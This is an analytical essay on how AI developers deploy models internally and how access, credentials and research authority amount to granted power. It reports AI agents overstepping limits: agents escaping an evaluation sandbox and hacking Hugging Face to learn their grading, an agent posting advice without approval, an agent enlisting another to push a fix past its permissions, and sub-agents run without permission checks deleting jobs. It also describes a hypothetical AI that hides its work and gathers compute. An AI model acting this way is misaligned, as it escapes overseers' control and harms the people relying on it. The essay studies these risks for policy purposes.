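Most writing on AI policy has concentrated on released products. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) examines use inside the developer. Most of the team worked at Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deceptive behaviour in AI systems. The paper defines internal deployment as making an AI system available for access or use "exclusively for the developing organization", and external deployment as release to the public or to private customers. Both count as deployment, which avoids the ambiguity in the guide.

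Internal deployment can last a long time. OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it. An Anthropic employee said the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, half a year before ChatGPT came out. Stix and colleagues expect such periods to grow, and think companies may eventually keep some models internal permanently. So far this has not become the rule, as companies still sell very capable models, but they have an incentive to keep some for themselves. A model that can do the work of AI researchers might be worth more to its developer as a researcher than as a product, and selling it would help competitors catch up.

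An internal model may also have fewer safeguards than the version customers get. Developers experiment with "helpful-only" models, which comply with every request, including harmful ones, and do not offer them to the public. A company that wants to sell a model has to worry about its reputation and whether customers will find the product reliable. Stix and colleagues think these incentives are weaker for a model used only inside the company. This is a problem for Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect market forces to do much to keep AI under control.

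Stix and colleagues describe two main threats. In one, a developer loses control of a system it uses for AI research. They imagine a company that gives an AI the broad task of improving that research. The AI cuts the cost of training by two thirds, so the company gives it harder problems and more resources. It then runs into ethics reviews, legal checks and people who want to change its goals. It does better at its task each time it quietly gets around one of these obstacles, so its training reinforces this behavior. Eventually it is hiding what it does and collecting computing power that nobody meant it to have.

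The story is hypothetical and depends on misalignment, which Narayanan and Kapoor regard as speculative. But it exposes a gap in their example of the paperclip-stealing robot. That robot fails early, while the AI in this story gets more access because it succeeds in its minor jobs.

Speed makes the same threat worse. Stix and colleagues assume that AI algorithms normally become three times as efficient each year, so a developer can match last year's performance with a third of the computing power. If AI researchers raised this to nine times a year, a year's normal progress would take six months, because 9^0.5 = 3. Stix and colleagues call this tripling the rate of progress, but the rate only doubles. Tripling it would mean a factor of 27 a year, and a year's normal progress in four months. In either case, the staff would have much less time to examine each model before the next one replaced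 it, even if the process never became full recursive self-improvement.

In the other threat, the AI follows instructions, and the danger comes from the people giving them. An executive and a few trusted researchers might have unrestricted access to a model far better than anyone else's. They could use it to gain economic or political power, in the worst case enough to overthrow a government. If the model's lead came from better software, outsiders would see no new data centres that might alert them.

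Narayanan and Kapoor have more reason to take this second threat seriously than the first, because they say they worry most about people using AI for their own ends, and they want to prevent concentrations of power. The threat could arise even if the AI had no goals of its own, but a company would have to secretly maintain a large lead. That is hard to reconcile with their view that others can match the best models within months, though a lead of a few months might still be enough to do a great deal of damage.

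Stix and colleagues admitted that they had no public evidence of what access internal systems had. The two threats they describe are best treated as reasons to investigate that access. OpenAI and Anthropic have since published some of the missing information.

### Deployment in law

Stix and colleagues also examined more than 20 laws and bills from the United States and the European Union to see whether "deploy" covered internal use, and thought that in most cases it could. Under the VET AI Act, a bill in the US Senate, a deployer would be an entity that operates an AI system "for internal use or for use by a third party". A Vermont bill expressly included developers who use their own systems. They would have had to submit a risk assessment before deployment and every two years afterwards, as well as test results at one, six and twelve months.

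Other texts are less explicit about internal use. Colorado's AI Act defines "deploy" as using a high-risk AI system, with no mention of who uses it. In a Texas bill, to deploy a system is to "put into effect or commercialize" it, and the "or" suggests that someone can put a system into effect without commercializing it. The EU's AI Act distinguishes placing a system on the market from putting it into service, and putting it into service includes supplying it "for own use". Stix and colleagues think this could cover internal deployment, and they consider that reading consistent with the Act's exemption for research.

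These definitions can't settle what Narayanan and Kapoor meant, but they do show that the wide reading is not an odd one invented by their critics. Still, a law can cover internal deployment without addressing its dangers. Stix and colleagues give the example of a Washington State bill against discrimination by automated tools. It might have applied to a developer that used AI to divide tasks among its research engineers, but it would not have helped if the AI had damaged the company's training systems.

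The regulation of older industries is a better model, which should appeal to anyone who thinks of AI as normal technology. In the United States, a company that wants to test-market a new chemical before its full commercial launch must first show the Environmental Protection Agency that it poses no unreasonable risk. The company must also stay within the quantity and number of exposed people it declared. Regulators likewise control who may possess dangerous biological agents, whether or not they are for sale.

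### Four hard cases

In the first phase of training a language model, a program gives the model some text, compares the model's prediction of the next word with the real one, and slightly adjusts the numbers inside the model. The program then discards the prediction. Nobody has used the model for a task, and its outputs have changed only the model, so this is development on either reading.

Later phases of training are harder to classify. Developers have agents attempt tasks with real tools and reward them for succeeding. The agents' commands run on real machines, and only a sandbox contains the effects. If the sandbox fails, a training run can cause damage even though nobody has decided to use the model for anything.

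People deploy a model when they decide to put it to work for some purpose other than building or measuring it. This definition is better than one that counts a training run as a deployment once it causes damage, which would make it impossible for the guide's sentence to be false. Under the better definition, damage during training is an exception to the guide's sentence, but not to the essay's more careful claim, which includes the word "primarily".

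A capability test is meant to measure what a model can do. To find out whether an agent can break into computers, testers have to give it a computer, some tools and something to attack. They have then granted it power without deploying it, and if all goes well, only a score leaves the test.

Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) counted three major incidents by early September 2026 in which agents had escaped their sandboxes, though it objected that the word "rogue" misleadingly makes agents sound human. Kapoor and Narayanan recount the best-known case, in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents reached the internet during an evaluation and hacked the AI company Hugging Face to find out how the evaluation was grading them.

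Cases like this suggest that even "primarily" may be too strong when applied to AI developers. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about capability and power doesn't require the sentence about deployment, so they would do better to drop it and rely on premise 1. Harm depends on power, and a model under test can have plenty of it.

The case of a coding assistant for staff counts heavily against the narrow reading. Suppose a bank and an AI developer both give their programmers the same assistant. On the narrow reading, the bank's programmers are using a deployed system and the developer's are not, although both groups are doing the same thing with the same model. If the assistant introduces a security flaw, the developer may well be worse off than the bank, because the developer's code might control the training of later models.

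Stix and colleagues distinguish three grades of use: light help with someone's work, support that takes over part of the work, and a "virtual worker" that makes its own decisions about a whole project. An assistant that suggests a few lines of code belongs to the first grade. The developer has deployed it but given it very little power, because its suggestions have no effect until a programmer accepts them. That power can grow without anyone noticing, as programmers who have accepted a hundred good suggestions may read the next one less carefully.

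Suppose a researcher describes an idea to an AI agent in the evening and goes home. The agent writes the code, starts the experiments, drops those that fail and has a summary ready by morning. It is a virtual worker at least until the researcher returns, and on the wide reading of "deployment" the developer has certainly deployed it, even if no customer ever hears of it.

Narayanan and Kapoor oppose giving an AI autonomous control over a data centre, but the joint statement does not specify how much of one an AI may run before it has too much control. This agent controls only a small part of a data centre for a few hours. A thousand such agents might occupy most of the cluster, each with a researcher's permission and none with control of the whole. For a single agent, the danger depends mainly on what else its login lets it access while the researcher is asleep.

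## Code access, credentials and computing resources as granted power

Access inside an AI developer may range from reading meeting notes to using the machines that train the next model. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "privileged tasks" for work that materially shapes a developer's AI research, its models or its operating infrastructure. These tasks include writing training code, generating training data, evaluating models and doing safety research. Unlike Stix and colleagues, Charnock and colleagues count any model that does such tasks inside the company, even if customers can use it too. Their choice suits the question of power better, because an agent that edits training code doesn't become safer when the company also sells it to customers.

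An agent needs access to do any of this. The questions to ask about each kind of access are what the agent could change with it, how far the change would spread, and whether people could reverse it. Reversibility matters because a mistake that a colleague can correct in a minute is little cause for concern.

To merge a change is to add it to the shared version of the code that the company actually uses. A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and anyone who copies them has copied the model. A training pipeline is the chain of data and programs that produces those numbers. Companies differ in who may grant what, but a typical arrangement looks roughly like this:

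| Access | What the agent can change | Who grants it | How far the effect reaches | Can people undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading code | Nothing directly | Whoever sets up the account, often for all engineers at once | Depends on what else the agent can write or send | Not if the information has left the company |
| Proposing changes that a person reviews | A draft | The team that owns the code | The reviewer's time, unless the reviewer accepts the draft | Yes, by rejecting it |
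| Merging changes without review | The company's working software | Managers who set the rules for that part of the code | Everything that runs on the code | Usually the code itself, but not what it did in the meantime |
| Holding credentials | Whatever the account can change | An employee who lends a login, or an administrator who creates an account | Every system that accepts the credential | They can cancel the credential, but must repair past actions one by one |
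| Starting large computing jobs | What runs on the cluster | A researcher with a share of the cluster | Other users of the cluster and the budget | They can stop the job, but the computing time is gone |
| Copying model weights | Where copies of the model exist | Security staff | Outside the company, if a copy gets out | No, once a copy is out |
| Changing a training pipeline | How later models behave | The team that trains the models | Every model that the pipeline produces, and its users | By training again, if someone notices |
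| Changing logging or monitoring | What people can find out afterwards | The security team, or whoever runs the tool | Everything the agent does while the records are off | They can restart the records, but not fill the gap |

Reading code modifies nothing, so it isn't power by Narayanan and Kapoor's definition. But it can make other access much more useful. Knowing how a safeguard works, for example, could help an agent do more with permission to edit it. OpenAI's internal coding agents can reach some company systems, inspect the code behind safeguards and in some cases try to alter those safeguards, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand.

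Anthropic no longer requires a human to review every code change before it is merged, so its AI agents can merge some changes rather than only propose them. In *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*, Jason Clinton, the company's deputy chief information security officer, reports that Claude writes about 80% of the code the company merges. An internal version of Claude Tag, one of its agent products, does more than half of all the merging. The company sorts its code by risk. Some entire codebases require human approval, while in others agents review and merge changes, and people later check a sample weighted towards the riskier ones.

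New reviewing agents at Anthropic start in "shadow mode", where they only post comments for a person to approve, and security staff try to sneak malicious changes past them. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that organisations extend trust gradually.

Having a reviewer doesn't guarantee much, though. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask users for permission before each action, and they approved about 93% of requests, according to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*. This does not prove that people were careless, since most of the requests may have been sensible. But Anthropic also found that people paid less attention to each request the more of them they saw, so a permission that depends on a tired reviewer may in practice differ little from one that requires no review.

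The theft of a model's weights is a single event that someone might catch, but a bad change to a training pipeline can go unnoticed. Anthropic requires two people to approve access to its weights, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's summary of a 186-page document. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes two training mistakes from the same document. In one, a faulty dataset taught a model to carry out bad behaviour that it was only supposed to report, and Anthropic restarted the training from an earlier point. In the other, filters meant to keep certain transcripts out of the training data failed unnoticed for several generations of models. The quoted passages do not attribute either mistake to an agent, but an agent with access to the training pipeline could make both.

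### One model in two places

Suppose a researcher's training jobs keep stopping because a disk is full, and she asks an AI model for help. Her company runs two copies of the model with identical weights, one in a chat window and one as an agent that can read and edit the code repository and run commands on the cluster.

The researcher pastes the error message into the chat window. The model replies that old checkpoints (saved copies of half-trained models) are filling the disk, and it supplies a command that deletes all checkpoints older than two weeks. This would usually be good advice, but two of the old checkpoints are the only copies of a model that a colleague is still studying. The command deletes nothing until the researcher copies it into a terminal and runs it, and she may recognise her colleague's folder before she does.

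Suppose she gives the same problem to the agent and goes to lunch. The agent reads the error message, reaches the same diagnosis and writes the same command, which the program around it executes in under a second. The agent then restarts forty jobs, which run without problems. The colleague discovers the loss on Monday.

The two copies know the same things about disks and make the same mistake, so no test could tell them apart if both had the same tools during it. Test scores alone therefore wouldn't show which copy to worry about. The outcomes differ only because someone at the company chose to give one copy a key to the cluster. The company can make the checkpoints safe again by taking away the agent's permission to delete files, without retraining the model or finding out what it "wants". This case supports Premises 1 and 2.

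Anthropic analyses the risk of its own agents in much the same way. It separates how likely a failure is from how much damage one could do, which it calls the blast radius. If *p* is the chance of a serious mistake on a given task and *D* is the damage in hours of lost work, the expected loss per task is

L = p × D

Suppose the chat copy makes such a mistake in 2% of tasks, the researcher catches nine out of ten of them, and each one she misses destroys 400 hours of work. The expected loss is 0.02 × 0.1 × 400 = 0.8 hours per task. The agent can inspect the system before it acts and might find that someone opened the checkpoints yesterday, so suppose it makes half as many mistakes. But nobody checks its commands, so the expected loss is 0.01 × 400 = 4 hours per task. In this example, access makes the expected loss five times as large, even though the system makes fewer mistakes.

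A better model that made a quarter as many of these mistakes would reduce the loss to one hour per task. But people tend to give more power to more capable systems. If the company then trusted the agent with ten times as much, the loss would rise to ten hours. These numbers are invented, but Anthropic describes the same tendency. It says that safeguards and training have steadily reduced the chance of failure, while the possible damage only grows as capabilities and access expand.

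The example also shows that the chat copy can cause some harm without having access to the cluster. One time in ten, the researcher runs the bad command herself, using her own access.

### A forum post at Meta

In March 2026, a software engineer at Meta was using an in-house agent to analyse a technical question a colleague had posted on an internal forum, according to The Information's *Inside Meta, a Rogue AI Agent Triggers Security Alert* (2026). The agent did the analysis, then posted an answer on the forum without the engineer's approval.

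The answer was wrong. An employee followed it and widened access to company and user-related data, according to Particle.news' *Meta Marks AI Agent Mishap as Sev 1*. Employees without authorization could see the data for about two hours. NDTV's *Rogue AI Agent At Meta Exposes Sensitive Data* reported that Meta classed the incident as "SEV1", its second-highest severity level. The company confirmed the incident to The Information but said that "no user data was mishandled". This is compatible with the exposure, since people can have access to data without misusing it.

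The cause of the exposure is less clear. The OECD's incident database entry, *Meta AI Agent Causes Unauthorized Data Exposure in Sev 1 Security Incident* (2026), attributes the breach to AI acting without authorization. Meta's spokesperson said that the agent took no technical action beyond posting bad advice, and that changes people made later exposed the data. These accounts do not really conflict, because the exposure required both the agent's post and an employee acting on it.

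If Meta's account is right, the agent had very little power of its own beyond being able to post on an engineering forum. Anyone ranking its permissions by risk beforehand would probably have put posting near the bottom. But the forum's readers include people who can change who sees the company's data, so a post could have effects as large as any reader's permissions allowed. Abizadeh's definition of social power, which includes what an agent can bring about with other people's help, describes this better than a list of permissions does.

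Narayanan and Kapoor could reasonably call this a normal accident. Human colleagues also post confident wrong answers, and companies survive these mistakes by limiting what any one of them can expose. On this view, the remedy lies in the permissions of the people around the agent rather than in the agent itself. But those permissions are also part of the agent's environment, which a team installing a coding assistant may not realize.

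### What counts as a grant

The forum's software accepted the Meta agent's post, so somebody had given the tool permission to write there, but the engineer had not approved the post. "Granted" can refer to what the software permits or to what a person has approved, and the two often differ. Narayanan and Kapoor's definition of power concerns only what the software permits, since an agent can modify its environment whether or not anyone wanted it to. However, their confidence that people will keep an AI's power low depends on somebody considering at some point what the agent should be able to do.

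Sometimes a person clearly grants the access. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic gave a copy of Claude Mythos 5 access to the company's internal Slack channels, documents and codebase so that the model could review its August risk report. That is a lot of access, but it had a definite purpose, and whoever approved it presumably knew what they were approving.

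Default settings are harder to classify. Someone chose them, but perhaps years ago and for a weaker model, and an employee who starts an agent today may never check them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says the company is building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards. This suggests that employees don't always know which safeguards are on.

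An agent that works under an employee's login inherits permissions that the company granted to a person. The company had interviewed and trained her, and it could fire her if she abused those permissions. It may also have tacitly relied on her being one person who works at human speed and for limited hours. The agent gets the permissions without these limits. Anthropic asks in its containment article whether an agent should have its own identity or act as an extension of the user, and suspects that the answer may be a blend. In Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, the user's credentials stay outside the agent's virtual machine (a simulated computer). The agent gets a narrower token for each session, which people can cancel without locking out the user.

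Even when agents have separate identities, their permissions can combine. Clinton describes an agent that investigates failures in Anthropic's live systems. It could write new documents, post in company channels and read production logs, but it could not deploy a fix. After an upgrade to its underlying model, it used Slack to ask a second Claude agent, which could write code, to push the fix. A human reviewer stopped the change, as the company had intended.

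Each of the three permissions was sensible. But permission to post in a channel is also permission to make requests of everyone who reads the channel, and at Anthropic the readers now include agents. If one agent has the set of permissions A and another has the set B, and the second will do what the first asks, then the first can have effects that draw on both:

effective access ≈ A ∪ B

Clinton concludes that an agent's boundaries have to account for its access to other agents. This is right, but it makes setting those boundaries much more work. Ten permissions can combine in 1,013 ways, counting every group of two or more, and no security team will review them all. Most of the combinations are harmless, but the few that aren't are hard to find.

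The model changed that day, but the agent's permissions seem not to have changed. The agent then tried something Anthropic had not expected. This is a small, real example of power rising with capability while the environment stays the same.

On one of Anthropic's most sensitive clusters, an employee gave an agent an open-ended task that involved starting other agents. The company was neither logging nor automatically monitoring that employee's use of AI. The main agent had old instructions to start its sub-agents with a setting that skips permission checks. One of the sub-agents then deleted a large number of jobs. According to rud.is, Anthropic learned about the unmonitored agents only because of the deletion. Anthropic believes the sub-agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but cannot confirm this because there is no record to check.

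People made each of the arrangements that gave the agent this power, but it seems unlikely that anyone ever approved an unmonitored agent with unrestricted permissions on that cluster. The employee chose the task and the cluster. Someone else had written the instructions about permission checks, perhaps long before, and the gap in monitoring arose separately.

Narayanan and Kapoor can say that this is still granted power, and by their definition they are right, because the agent did not break into anything. They could add that companies have long had this problem with human employees, who collect permissions as they change roles and rarely give any up. Premise 3 holds because people designed each part of the environment. Premise 4 holds too, because the agent deleted jobs, which was bad for the people running them but nowhere near a catastrophe.

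The incident does weaken one reason for believing premise 4, which is that if all of an AI's power comes from people, they must have weighed it up. Here people weighed up each part of that power separately, at different times and for different purposes, but nobody decided whether to grant the combination. An organisation can't hold back power that it doesn't know it has given, even if everyone in it is as cautious as Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

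### What developers disclose about access

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report analysed the threat of a model that has "access to powerful affordances within an organization" and uses them to tamper with that organisation's systems or decisions. An affordance is something that one's surroundings allow one to do, so this access is close to granted power. At the time, Claude Opus 4.6 was the model Anthropic used most internally, and the company reported heavy use of it for coding and generating data. Anthropic's April update, on Claude Mythos Preview, described nearly the same threat and again gave the example of a model that alters the results of safety research.

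In May, Anthropic said that a year earlier it would have rejected "out of hand" the idea of giving Claude enough access to take down an internal service. By May such access was routine, and the company said it made its developers more productive. The change could reflect proper caution, with access following evidence of reliability, or it could reflect people getting used to such access. Anthropic's explanation includes some of each, since it cites better safeguards but also the growing benefits it would forgo by not using agents that can do a whole team's work.

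Some of the access now belongs to an unreleased Anthropic system called Model 2. Anthropic's August report revealed the system, which its staff "heavily used", according to SiliconANGLE. thezvi adds that the company intends to keep it internal and considers it somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. Because no customer can use Model 2, any power it has in the world comes through Anthropic.

These disclosures are unusually candid, and thezvi points out that Anthropic did not have to make many of them. But the company chooses what form they take. Charnock and colleagues propose that developers instead answer a standard set of questions every 90 days, or sooner if something significant changes. The questions cover what internal models can do, how the developer uses them, what safeguards it has and how it governs their use.

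Several of the questions concern power directly. One is whether the models usually work for seconds, minutes, hours or days without a person steering them. Another is which uses the company prohibits. The suggested examples include letting models deploy code to production autonomously, see customer data without supervision, modify their own weights and use the computing clusters. A third is what proportion of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews, and how. An answer to the third would be useful because Clinton's article gives the share of all code that Claude writes and the share that an agent merges, but no separate figure for the code that trains new models.

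Developers have some good reasons to keep these details private. A detailed account of which agent holds which credential would help an attacker, and perhaps a misaligned model that read it. Charnock and colleagues suggest publishing summaries and giving the details to regulators or trusted outside evaluators. They admit that outsiders would still find it hard to verify the answers. A company could also give wrong answers in good faith if it did not know about its own unmonitored agents.

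They consider four questions the most urgent, on the grounds that outsiders would learn a great deal from the answers with little burden on the companies. One is the question about reviewing pipeline changes. The other three concern which worrying behaviours the company watches for, how its internal models' abilities differ from those of its public ones, and which safeguards it has. The question about prohibited uses is not among the four.

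If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that harm depends on power, this is the wrong order. A regulator who knows that an internal model is better at hacking than the public version knows something about its capability, but would also need to know which systems the model can access to judge the danger. The proposed questions do not include a request for a list of the permissions that internal agents hold. The question about prohibited uses comes closest, but an agent could hold credentials for the computing cluster without breaking any rule if nobody had written a rule against it.

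## Authority over research and the limits outside the company

A complete list of an agent's permissions would leave out part of its influence, because an agent with no credentials can still affect a company's next model if researchers follow its training advice. This influence depends on research authority, which is the right to choose, run, judge or approve research work. A developer can grant an agent only part of this authority.

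Suppose a team wants its next model to be better at chemistry and thinks the training data should include more laboratory reports. The work requires authority at four levels:

| Level | In this example | What it changes directly | What must happen before it affects the next model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running experiments | Training a small model on each of ten data mixtures | What the cluster is doing | People must use the results |
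| Choosing experiments | Picking the ten mixtures | Which results will exist | Someone must run the experiments and use the results |
| Judging results | Declaring the seventh mixture the best | What the team believes | The team must act on the verdict |
| Approving changes | Putting the seventh mixture into the full training run | The next model | The training run must finish |

### Influence that arrives late

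Narayanan and Kapoor define power as the ability to modify one's environment, and their definition doesn't specify how soon the change must happen. Someone who approves a data mixture in March has modified a model that customers first use in September, so approving changes is power, potentially a lot of it. Running experiments is a more limited kind of power. Experiments use machines and money, but they don't change the next model unless somebody uses the results.

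Choosing and judging are harder to classify because the power they give an agent depends on what people do with its answers. Declaring one mixture the best changes nothing on the cluster by itself, and in that respect judgment resembles a capability such as proving theorems. But if the team adopts the agent's verdicts without checking them, the agent determines what goes into the model, although it has no permission to edit anything. If the team repeats the analysis, the same verdict is only a suggestion. The agent is equally skilled in both cases and only its power differs, as premise 2 would lead one to expect.

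A human decision therefore limits an agent's power only if the person might realistically decide otherwise. Suppose people recheck a fraction *r* of an agent's verdicts, and notice a mistake with probability *d* when they do. The share of its mistakes that survive is

s = 1 − r × d

If people recheck 20% of the verdicts and catch three quarters of the mistakes among those, s = 1 − 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.85. The company could truthfully report that a person approves every change to the next model, even though 85% of the agent's wrong verdicts would reach that person uncorrected.

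The delay also makes mistakes more damaging. Someone usually notices a deleted file within days, but a misleading experiment may go unnoticed until the company has finished training a model. By then, researchers may have based a dozen other choices on the experiment.

### How much research OpenAI's agents do

In October 2026, OpenAI's agents completed without human help an estimated 46% of delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. OpenAI published these figures in November in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

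The agents' success depended heavily on the kind of task. Between August 1 and October 18, they succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but at only 25% of those that involved writing code for inference and serving, the software that runs a finished model for its users. Monitoring is mostly part of running experiments, though an agent also makes a small judgment when it decides that a training run looks healthy. A breakdown of the failures would make the 79% more informative, since a false alarm wastes an engineer's evening while a missed fault might spoil weeks of training.

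EconoTimes also reports OpenAI's caution that researchers may have changed which tasks they assigned to agents. If half of the tasks were monitoring and half were serving code, the two success rates above would average 52%. If researchers then learned to delegate four monitoring tasks for every serving task, the average would rise to 68% without any improvement in the agents. People at OpenAI decide what to delegate, and that decision is itself a use of research authority.

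Spending on agents has risen even faster than their success rate. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, up from a little over $600 in mid-August, and researchers at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth. These amounts are calculated at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and a shift to more expensive models may explain some of the increase. Agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers 2 to 4 hours* (2026). Neither spending nor running time is strong evidence of how much authority agents have, because a company could spend ten times as much on agents that never choose an experiment.

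OpenAI's September report contains some evidence about who makes research choices. Over half of its agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the preceding six months had needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI also sorted the agents' output using a scheme from the research group Epoch AI, which divides AI research into deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. High-level planning made up a minimal fraction of the text the agents produced, but this is a poorer measure of authority because a decision to abandon a project takes one sentence, while the code for it takes thousands of lines.

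The staff OpenAI interviewed in the autumn still criticised the agents' research judgment. They credited people with the ideas they discussed for the model GPT-6 Astra. But they said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped generate key insights about pretraining (the phase in which a model learns to predict text) for that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that their own edge in ideas would last. "Helped generate" could mean anything from spotting an odd curve to proposing a new method, but this is the best sign so far that OpenAI's agents have begun to influence which ideas the company pursues.

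People still hold the power to approve research. After its agents hacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy. Reinforcement learning is the training phase that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. The agents had no authority to decide whether training continued, however much they had contributed to those models.

### Choosing and judging at Anthropic

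Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model some code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and that Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. These speedups depend on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, but the comparison with a person is fair, and Mythos Preview is clearly superhuman at this task. People set both the goal and the test of success, so the model needs authority only to run experiments.

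Another of Anthropic's experiments gave agents more freedom. It concerned whether a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. The researchers measured how well the weak supervisor did on its own (the floor) and how well the strong model did when they trained it on correct answers (the ceiling). They then scored each method by the share of the gap it recovered:

share recovered = (result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

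If the floor were 60 points and the ceiling 80, a method that scored 70 would have recovered half the gap. Two human researchers recovered about 23% in roughly a week. Agents recovered 97% over 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed every experiment themselves, so within the project they had authority to choose experiments as well as run them. But people had picked the problem and written the scoring rules, and they still had to judge whether a high score meant what they hoped. The result also did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

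Anthropic has also tried to compare Claude's research choices with those of its staff. It took 129 moments from real sessions in which a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction, showed various models the work up to that point, and had them propose a next step. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, then judged whether the model's step or the researcher's was better. The judge preferred Claude Opus 4.5's step 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time.

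Anthropic chose these moments because the researcher had made a mistake, which favours the model. In 127 other moments, where the researcher had made a strong choice, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. If researchers go wrong at one decision in ten, always following the model would improve on their own choice in about 0.1 × 64% + 0.9 × 20% = 24% of cases. That makes Claude useful for a second opinion, but doesn't justify letting it choose by itself. The judge was also a copy of Claude, so it may prefer the way Claude thinks.

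Claude also has some authority to judge, because it reviews proposed code changes. Anthropic calculated that an automated review of every change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its chatbot site, which is impressive because people had missed those bugs.

Anthropic has since begun to publish an estimate of the share of its research that AI leads, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The share was 26% in August, up from under 1% in February, according to The Rundown AI. AI leads a task if it completes most of it from a broad prompt under human supervision. In one example, Claude diagnosed and repaired a broken pipeline, chose and ran the tests, judged their results, and then asked an engineer whether to deploy the fix. The engineer kept the right to approve it. The estimate relies partly on Claude's own ratings,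 which is a limitation in a measure of how much Anthropic depends on Claude.

METR, an outside group that evaluates AI systems, estimated in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that on tasks with clear goals, Anthropic was improving 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR thought AI assistance probably explained most of the speedup, but it had no controlled experiment to rely on, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

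The figures from the two companies show that agents have broad authority to run experiments and growing authority to choose which ones to run on a given problem. They also judge some results, mainly in code. People still choose the problems and approve what goes into the next model. So far this fits Narayanan and Kapoor's account of organisations that extend trust step by step.

### Weaknesses in cryptography

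Research can also produce knowledge that is dangerous even if no one builds a new model. Much of internet encryption relies on mathematical problems that are easy to set but extremely hard to solve, such as finding two large prime numbers from their product. Anyone who discovered a shortcut might be able to read private messages or forge digital signatures.

In a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, Anthropic (2026) announced that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, so they have always existed. The companies told the US government, consulted it about what to disclose and when, and restricted access to the findings. They are not publishing their methods.

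The companies also said the findings were no immediate threat to the public. On December 2, the National Security Agency (NSA) called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information, while three federal bodies, including the NSA, said in a statement that they had found no immediate and widespread threat. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) notes that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two notices, and that the companies named no affected algorithm. Both notices could be true if an attack is possible in principle but takes skill or computing power that few people have.

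This case supports the distinction between capability and power quite well. Finding a flaw in a mathematical problem is a capability by Narayanan and Kapoor's definition, just like proving a theorem. The models helped to find something that could do enormous harm, but the discovery itself did no immediate harm. What happened next depended on people, who chose to withhold the results and warn the government. The remedy, replacing the vulnerable encryption with post-quantum cryptography, also resembles the defences that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. Post-quantum cryptography relies on different mathematics and does not share the weaknesses.

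The restrictions cover only some of the danger, however. A company can cancel a stolen credential, but it cannot cancel a mathematical fact. Two companies found weaknesses independently of each other, so others probably can as well, and Anthropic and OpenAI themselves point out that American labs are not the only research labs. Suppose five other developers each have a 10% chance of making such a discovery before the world has changed its encryption. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is

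1 − 0.9^5 ≈ 0.41

The numbers are invented. Secrecy about methods may well reduce the 10%, but neither company can decide what a third developer does with its own discovery.

Restricting access to a document also does not remove the ability that produced it. If a model helped find the weakness once, someone with a copy of the model might use it to find the weakness again. Anthropic and OpenAI seem to recognise this, since they have tightened security around their most capable models and are adding safeguards to internal as well as commercial models. Access to the model's weights may therefore be as sensitive as access to the findings.

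Slow diffusion is part of the problem here, although Narayanan and Kapoor usually find it reassuring, because the defence works only after organisations have adopted it. Anthropic and OpenAI understand the threat and employ some of the world's best engineers. They have brought their change of encryption forward by years, but still expect to finish only in the first half of 2027. A hospital with old software will presumably take longer, and will stay exposed until it finishes.

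The companies have not explained how much of the work the models did or whether a person suggested where to look, so the case does not show that an AI had authority to choose the research. It does show that authority only to run experiments can produce something dangerous, if the people who judge and approve the results are willing to keep it secret. In this case they were willing to, and they informed the government, but a company that wanted to exploit the discovery could have told nobody.

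### Limits that better design cannot remove

Narayanan and Kapoor think limits in the outside world make it hard to cause a catastrophe with only research authority inside one company. In the guide, they write that many of the limits to AI's power "are (and should be) external" to AI systems, so an AI cannot overcome them by improving its own technical design.

Their argument resembles Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. If some work speeds up *k* times and makes up a fraction *p* of the total, the whole process speeds up by

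S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/k)

If a drug needs three years of design and 12 years of clinical trials, design takes up a fifth of the total time. Even if AI made the design instantaneous, the whole process would still take 12 years instead of 15, a speed-up of 1.25 times. Anthropic, which expects far more from AI than Narayanan and Kapoor do, accepts this point. More intelligence cannot reveal what a drug does over decades of use or bring forward a constitutionally scheduled election.

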